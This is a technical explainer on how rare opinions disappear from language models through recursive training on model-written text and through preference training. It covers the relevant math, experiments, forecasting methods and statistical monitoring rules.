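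Fresh human data prevents the permanent loss of a rare opinion. In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) proves that without such data the model ends up giving a single answer, while with any steady supply, however small, the shares of each answer keep fluctuating around the human ones. If people supply 10 of the 100 answers in each round, there is a 9.6 percent chance per round that at least one of those 10 is "not at all", so a lost view returns after about ten rounds on average. Borkar calls the remaining damage degeneration, because the long-run average shares are right but any one model's shares are a noisier estimate of the human ones.

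Keeping old text in the training data also slows the loss of rare opinions. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses a process in which new text replaces only a fraction α of the collection in each round. A view missing from the new text then loses only that fraction of its share. If α is one tenth, a view with a 1 percent share falls to 0.9 percent instead of to zero.

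### Drift in text that models wrote

Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to recursive training in 2023 and 2024. They called it early model collapse when a model loses the rare parts of its data, and late model collapse when its output narrows to something unlike the original data. In their experiments, language models produced repeated phrases within ten rounds of training.

Some fast collapses may come from the experimental set-up. *Break Step* (2026) compares chains that reuse the same random draws in every round with chains that use new, independent ones. Seven models lost diversity quickly with reused draws but kept it with independent draws. Reusing draws repeats the same chance errors in each round, so they can't cancel out.

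Riis separates drift, the accidental loss described above, from selection, in which publishing, ranking or checking favours some texts over others. Drift changes a view's share in a random direction, so the average share over many runs stays the same. If the share falls in nearly every run, something other than drift is lowering it.

By that test, the changes seen in recent experiments with language models are more than drift. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, retrained eight small models for five rounds on a pool of text that all eight had written. When each model supplied an equal share of the pool, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. The rate fell in every round of every version of the experiment. Counting distinct four-word sequences, a usual check for collapse, would have missed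 this, because at least 94 percent of each model's sequences were still distinct. When human text filled a quarter or half of the pool, the models changed in the same way but more slowly.

The closest test on opinions used tweets by US senators. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained small models for 20 rounds on a growing pool of human and model-written posts, and had a larger model rate the political lean of the output. Extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing tweets tended to become less common and neutral tweets more common, while the shares of moderate tweets on both sides held steady. This change may not show up in the average lean, which stays the same if both extremes shrink equally.

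The pattern suggests that the models are biased towards neutral text, although the rater's errors could also contribute to it. Kovač and colleagues rated 250 texts per round, so a category with a true share of 1 percent would be missing from 8 percent of samples by chance. Senators' tweets are also not a sample of the public's views, and the models had only one to two billion parameters.

### Loss by preference training

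Many developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This can nearly eliminate a minority answer in one round, even if nothing is lost by chance. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive how far the answer's share falls in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer answer A and 20 percent prefer answer B.

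1. A reward model gives each answer a score, r, chosen so that the odds of a rater preferring A are exp(r(A) − r(B)). The odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so the scores differ by ln 4 = 1.39.
2. Training then maximises the average score minus β × KL(Q‖R), where R is the list of shares in the reference model from which training started. The penalty weight β sets how strongly the new model must resemble the old one.
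3. The best possible Q gives each answer a share proportional to R × exp(r/β).
4. The odds of A over B are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(ln 4/β), which equals 4^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 4 to the power 10, or 1,048,576. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the new model gives B about once in a million answers, although one rater in five preferred it.

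The penalty does little to stop this because it uses the direction of KL that stays finite when an opinion vanishes. Dropping B adds 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.07 to the penalty but raises the average score by half of 1.39, or 0.69. A weight of 1 would reproduce the 80–20 split, but Slocum and colleagues put typical weights between 0.01 and 0.1. Even if raters split 55 to 45, the minority answer keeps a share of 12 percent at a weight of 0.1 but only about one in 500 million at 0.01. With no penalty, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse.

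More data would reduce drift but not this loss, because a larger sample of raters would only measure the 80 percent more precisely. The loss is also in the same direction in every run, so it shows up in a minority answer's average retained share.

The calculation describes the ideal end point of training, which a real model may not reach. It also concerns the raters who prefer an answer, and they may not hold the view it expresses, because a rater may reward a clear statement of an opinion they reject.

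Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into a term that rewards variety, with weight α, and a term that rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Setting α to 1 gives B its 20 percent if the reference model assigns the answers equal probability. In their experiments an intermediate setting worked best, because output quality fell when α was high. Some disagreement among raters is also random error, which there is no reason to reproduce. For one-letter answers, α/β acts like a decoding temperature. Undoing the effect of a β of 0.1 would take a temperature of 10, and a temperature of 2 raises B only to about one in a thousand.

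### Views a model no longer gives on request

A model that never volunteers a view may still express it when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this ability survives one-sided training. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group. The questions covered six such pairs of values. They held back 1,536 questions for testing and trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each pair, for a total of 12 runs per model.

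The study measured three things. The default is how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt names no perspective. Steerability is the fraction of questions on which the model follows instructions to take either side. Recognition is the fraction of questions on which it can tell which answer matches each side.

For Llama-3.1, three passes through examples of the preferred answers raised the default from an even split to 100 percent. Steerability fell from 88 to 0.9 percent and recognition from 76 to 11 percent. Most of the losses came early, with steerability down to 27 percent after 48 training steps. The losses were about as large on work and family, two topics that the training had left out.

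The models retained some ability to express the views. When they wrote in their own words and the prompt asked for the untrained side, a judge placed their answers at 5.12, down from 6.28 before training, on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. Brief training on recognition questions also brought both recognition and steerability above 90 percent, while the model largely kept its trained default. A researcher who finds a zero count should therefore also ask for the view directly, in free text as well as multiple choice.

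RLHF produced weaker effects at moderate settings than the formula predicts. At a penalty weight of 0.1 (β = 10 in Dierking and colleagues' notation), the trained side was the default on only 57 percent of questions, although every preference label favoured it. At a weight of 0.001, it was the default on 92 percent. The 57 percent figure is rough because the model put only 13 percent of its probability on the two answer letters at that setting. Learned scores can also differ by much less than the formula assumes.

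The experiment deliberately trained models towards one of two views, not necessarily rare ones, and ran each configuration once. It shows that training can remove access to a view, but not how often ordinary training does so. To counter this, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the mix of perspectives near a stated target. Any view in the target then retains some probability, even when the KL penalty is very weak, but that probability can still be tiny if the view scores much lower than the others.

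### Forecasting a loss before it happens

Measuring how often a rare category disappears by running many full chains of training takes a lot of computation. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) estimate this risk using models trained for only one round. They worked with generators of two-dimensional points and of small images, and trained each new model on 128 examples. A fixed number of these were real and the rest came from the previous model, sometimes with random noise added.

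The core of a rare category is its most typical examples. A chain of training rounds fails if, after six rounds, the core has less than half of its share in the original data. A chain that drops below half earlier but recovers by the sixth round does not fail.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Run a few short chains and save their output.
2. From this output and real data, build training sets with different numbers of rare examples. Train a separate model on each and record how often it produces the category and its core.
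3. Calculate the chance of every possible number of rare examples in the next training set. The real, unaltered synthetic and noisy synthetic examples each follow their own binomial distribution, and the three numbers add up.
4. Repeat the calculation for six rounds, then use the single-round models to find the chance that the last model falls below half.

Suppose a model copies its training data exactly, a view starts at 1 percent, and each round has 100 answers with no fresh data. One answer is expected to express the view, so a count below half of that must be zero. The risk of falling that low within six rounds is therefore the chance that the view disappears completely, about 76 percent.

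Zhang and colleagues finalized their forecasts before running the full chains used to test them. The table gives the average gap between the forecast and observed risk of failure, in percentage points.

| Test | Forecast error | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,178 simulated counting problems | 0.49 | 1.85 with a bell-curve approximation |
| Nine generators of two-dimensional points | 2.60 to 5.69 | 9.45 to 23.50 when the single-round models ignored the noise |
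| A tenth generator, standard DDIM | 16.38 | 34.72 when the single-round models ignored the noise |
| Images without noise, 16 settings | 3.35 | 2.77 expected from the limited number of test chains alone |
| Images with and without noise, 4 settings | 3.14 | 10.78 when assuming that models copy their data's proportions |

The method failed on standard DDIM because that generator changed from round to round. By the sixth round, outliers made up 47 percent of its output in the rare category, and the single-round models did not represent them. Shortening its sampling process cut the outliers to 12.5 percent and the forecast error to 4.91 points. A check meant to spot such unstable generators in advance was only partly successful. It classed four of five new generators as stable, but only two of the four met every accuracy condition.

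On images without noise, estimating the risks from 5,694 single-round fits gave an error of 3.96 points on settings left out of the calibration. Estimating the same risks from full chains took 18,816 fits and gave an error of 6.36 points.

The result most relevant to opinions comes from an experiment on pictures of T-shirts and bags, in which bags made up 20 percent of the original data. Each round used 128 training images, of which 72 were real and 56 were synthetic images with noise. The noise made some T-shirts look enough like bags that a classifier labeled them as bags, and it made typical bags less typical. After six rounds, the classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their reference share, compared with 82 percent without noise.

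Counting only the category would have shown no loss. The average core share was not a sufficient warning either, because it was above the failure line at 57 percent even though 35 percent of the individual chains had fallen below that line.

Coding free-text opinions could hide a loss in the same way. If a researcher codes every critical answer as "distrusts vaccines", the code's share might stay at 5 percent while remarks that some people have concerns replace firm refusals. Coding the clearest statements of a view separately would reveal the change. The third step of the forecast also applies unchanged to listed answers, as long as each training set contains a fixed number of independent answers from each source.

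Nobody has yet tested the rest on opinions. Zhang and colleagues used no language models or preference training, and their noisy image test covered only one pair of categories, in which the "rare" one made up 20 percent. Their single-round fits also apply only to the kind of training that produced them. When they used fits made without noise to forecast the results for noisy images, they predicted a 9 percent risk, but the true figure was about 35 percent. A developer who changed the penalty weight or the decoding rule would probably need new fits, and thousands of fits take far more computation for a language model than for a small image generator.

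### What to monitor

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as choosing a score, estimating its normal behaviour and applying a rule that detects lasting departures from it. For rare opinions, the score should be the retained share of each opinion on each question, recorded separately for every round. Averaging over opinions would miss drift, as the 1,000-question example shows.

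The questions, answer options, decoding settings and coding rules have to stay the same in every round, but the random draws should be new each time. The judge, the model that codes the answers, must also stay the same. If a provider updates it, an opinion can seem to become rarer when only the coding has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitors the judge separately for this reason. A simple way to do this is to store a set of coded answers and have the judge code them again in every round.

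Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If a researcher tests one opinion at the 5 percent level in each of 20 rounds, and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Checking after every new answer makes the problem worse. In *Who Drifted*, a standard test repeated in this way raised false alarms on 75 percent of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67 percent in another. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

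Confidence sequences avoid this problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines them as intervals that hold at every look simultaneously, so a researcher can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. A related test for a rare opinion needs only a running score, which starts at 1. Each answer that expresses the view multiplies the score by 0.1, and each answer that doesn't multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each factor is the probability of that result if the model expresses the view in 0.1 percent of answers, divided by its probability if the model does so in 1 percent.

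If the true share is at least 1 percent, the score does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher looks. A model that has lost the view reaches 20 after 332 answers, slightly more than the 299 that the zero-count test needs. Each answer that expresses the view adds about 255 to the number of answers needed. The score should restart with each new model, because evidence that an older model expressed the view would delay the alarm. With 20 models to check, raising the threshold from 20 to 400 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5 percent.

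If the next model learns only from the current one, an alarm that triggers only when a view's count reaches zero comes too late. The right threshold depends on how many answers the next round will use. With 1,000 answers, the chance that a view vanishes in the next round is 0.004 percent if its current share is 1 percent, 0.7 percent at a share of 0.5 percent, 14 percent at 0.2 percent, and 37 percent at 0.1 percent. An alarm set at half the view's share among humans would therefore leave time to act. Detecting that drop with about 80 percent power takes roughly 4,000 answers per round if the researcher corrects for testing over 20 rounds, or 2,000 for a single test.

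The response should depend on the cause. If some rare opinions have vanished while others have grown, and their average retained share is still near 1, the likely cause is drift, and larger samples or more human answers will slow it. If most rare opinions are shrinking together, developers need to look for whatever favours the other answers, such as the penalty weight or a filter on the training text. Once an opinion has reached zero, developers can restore it only with data from outside the training loop, so they should keep the original human answers.
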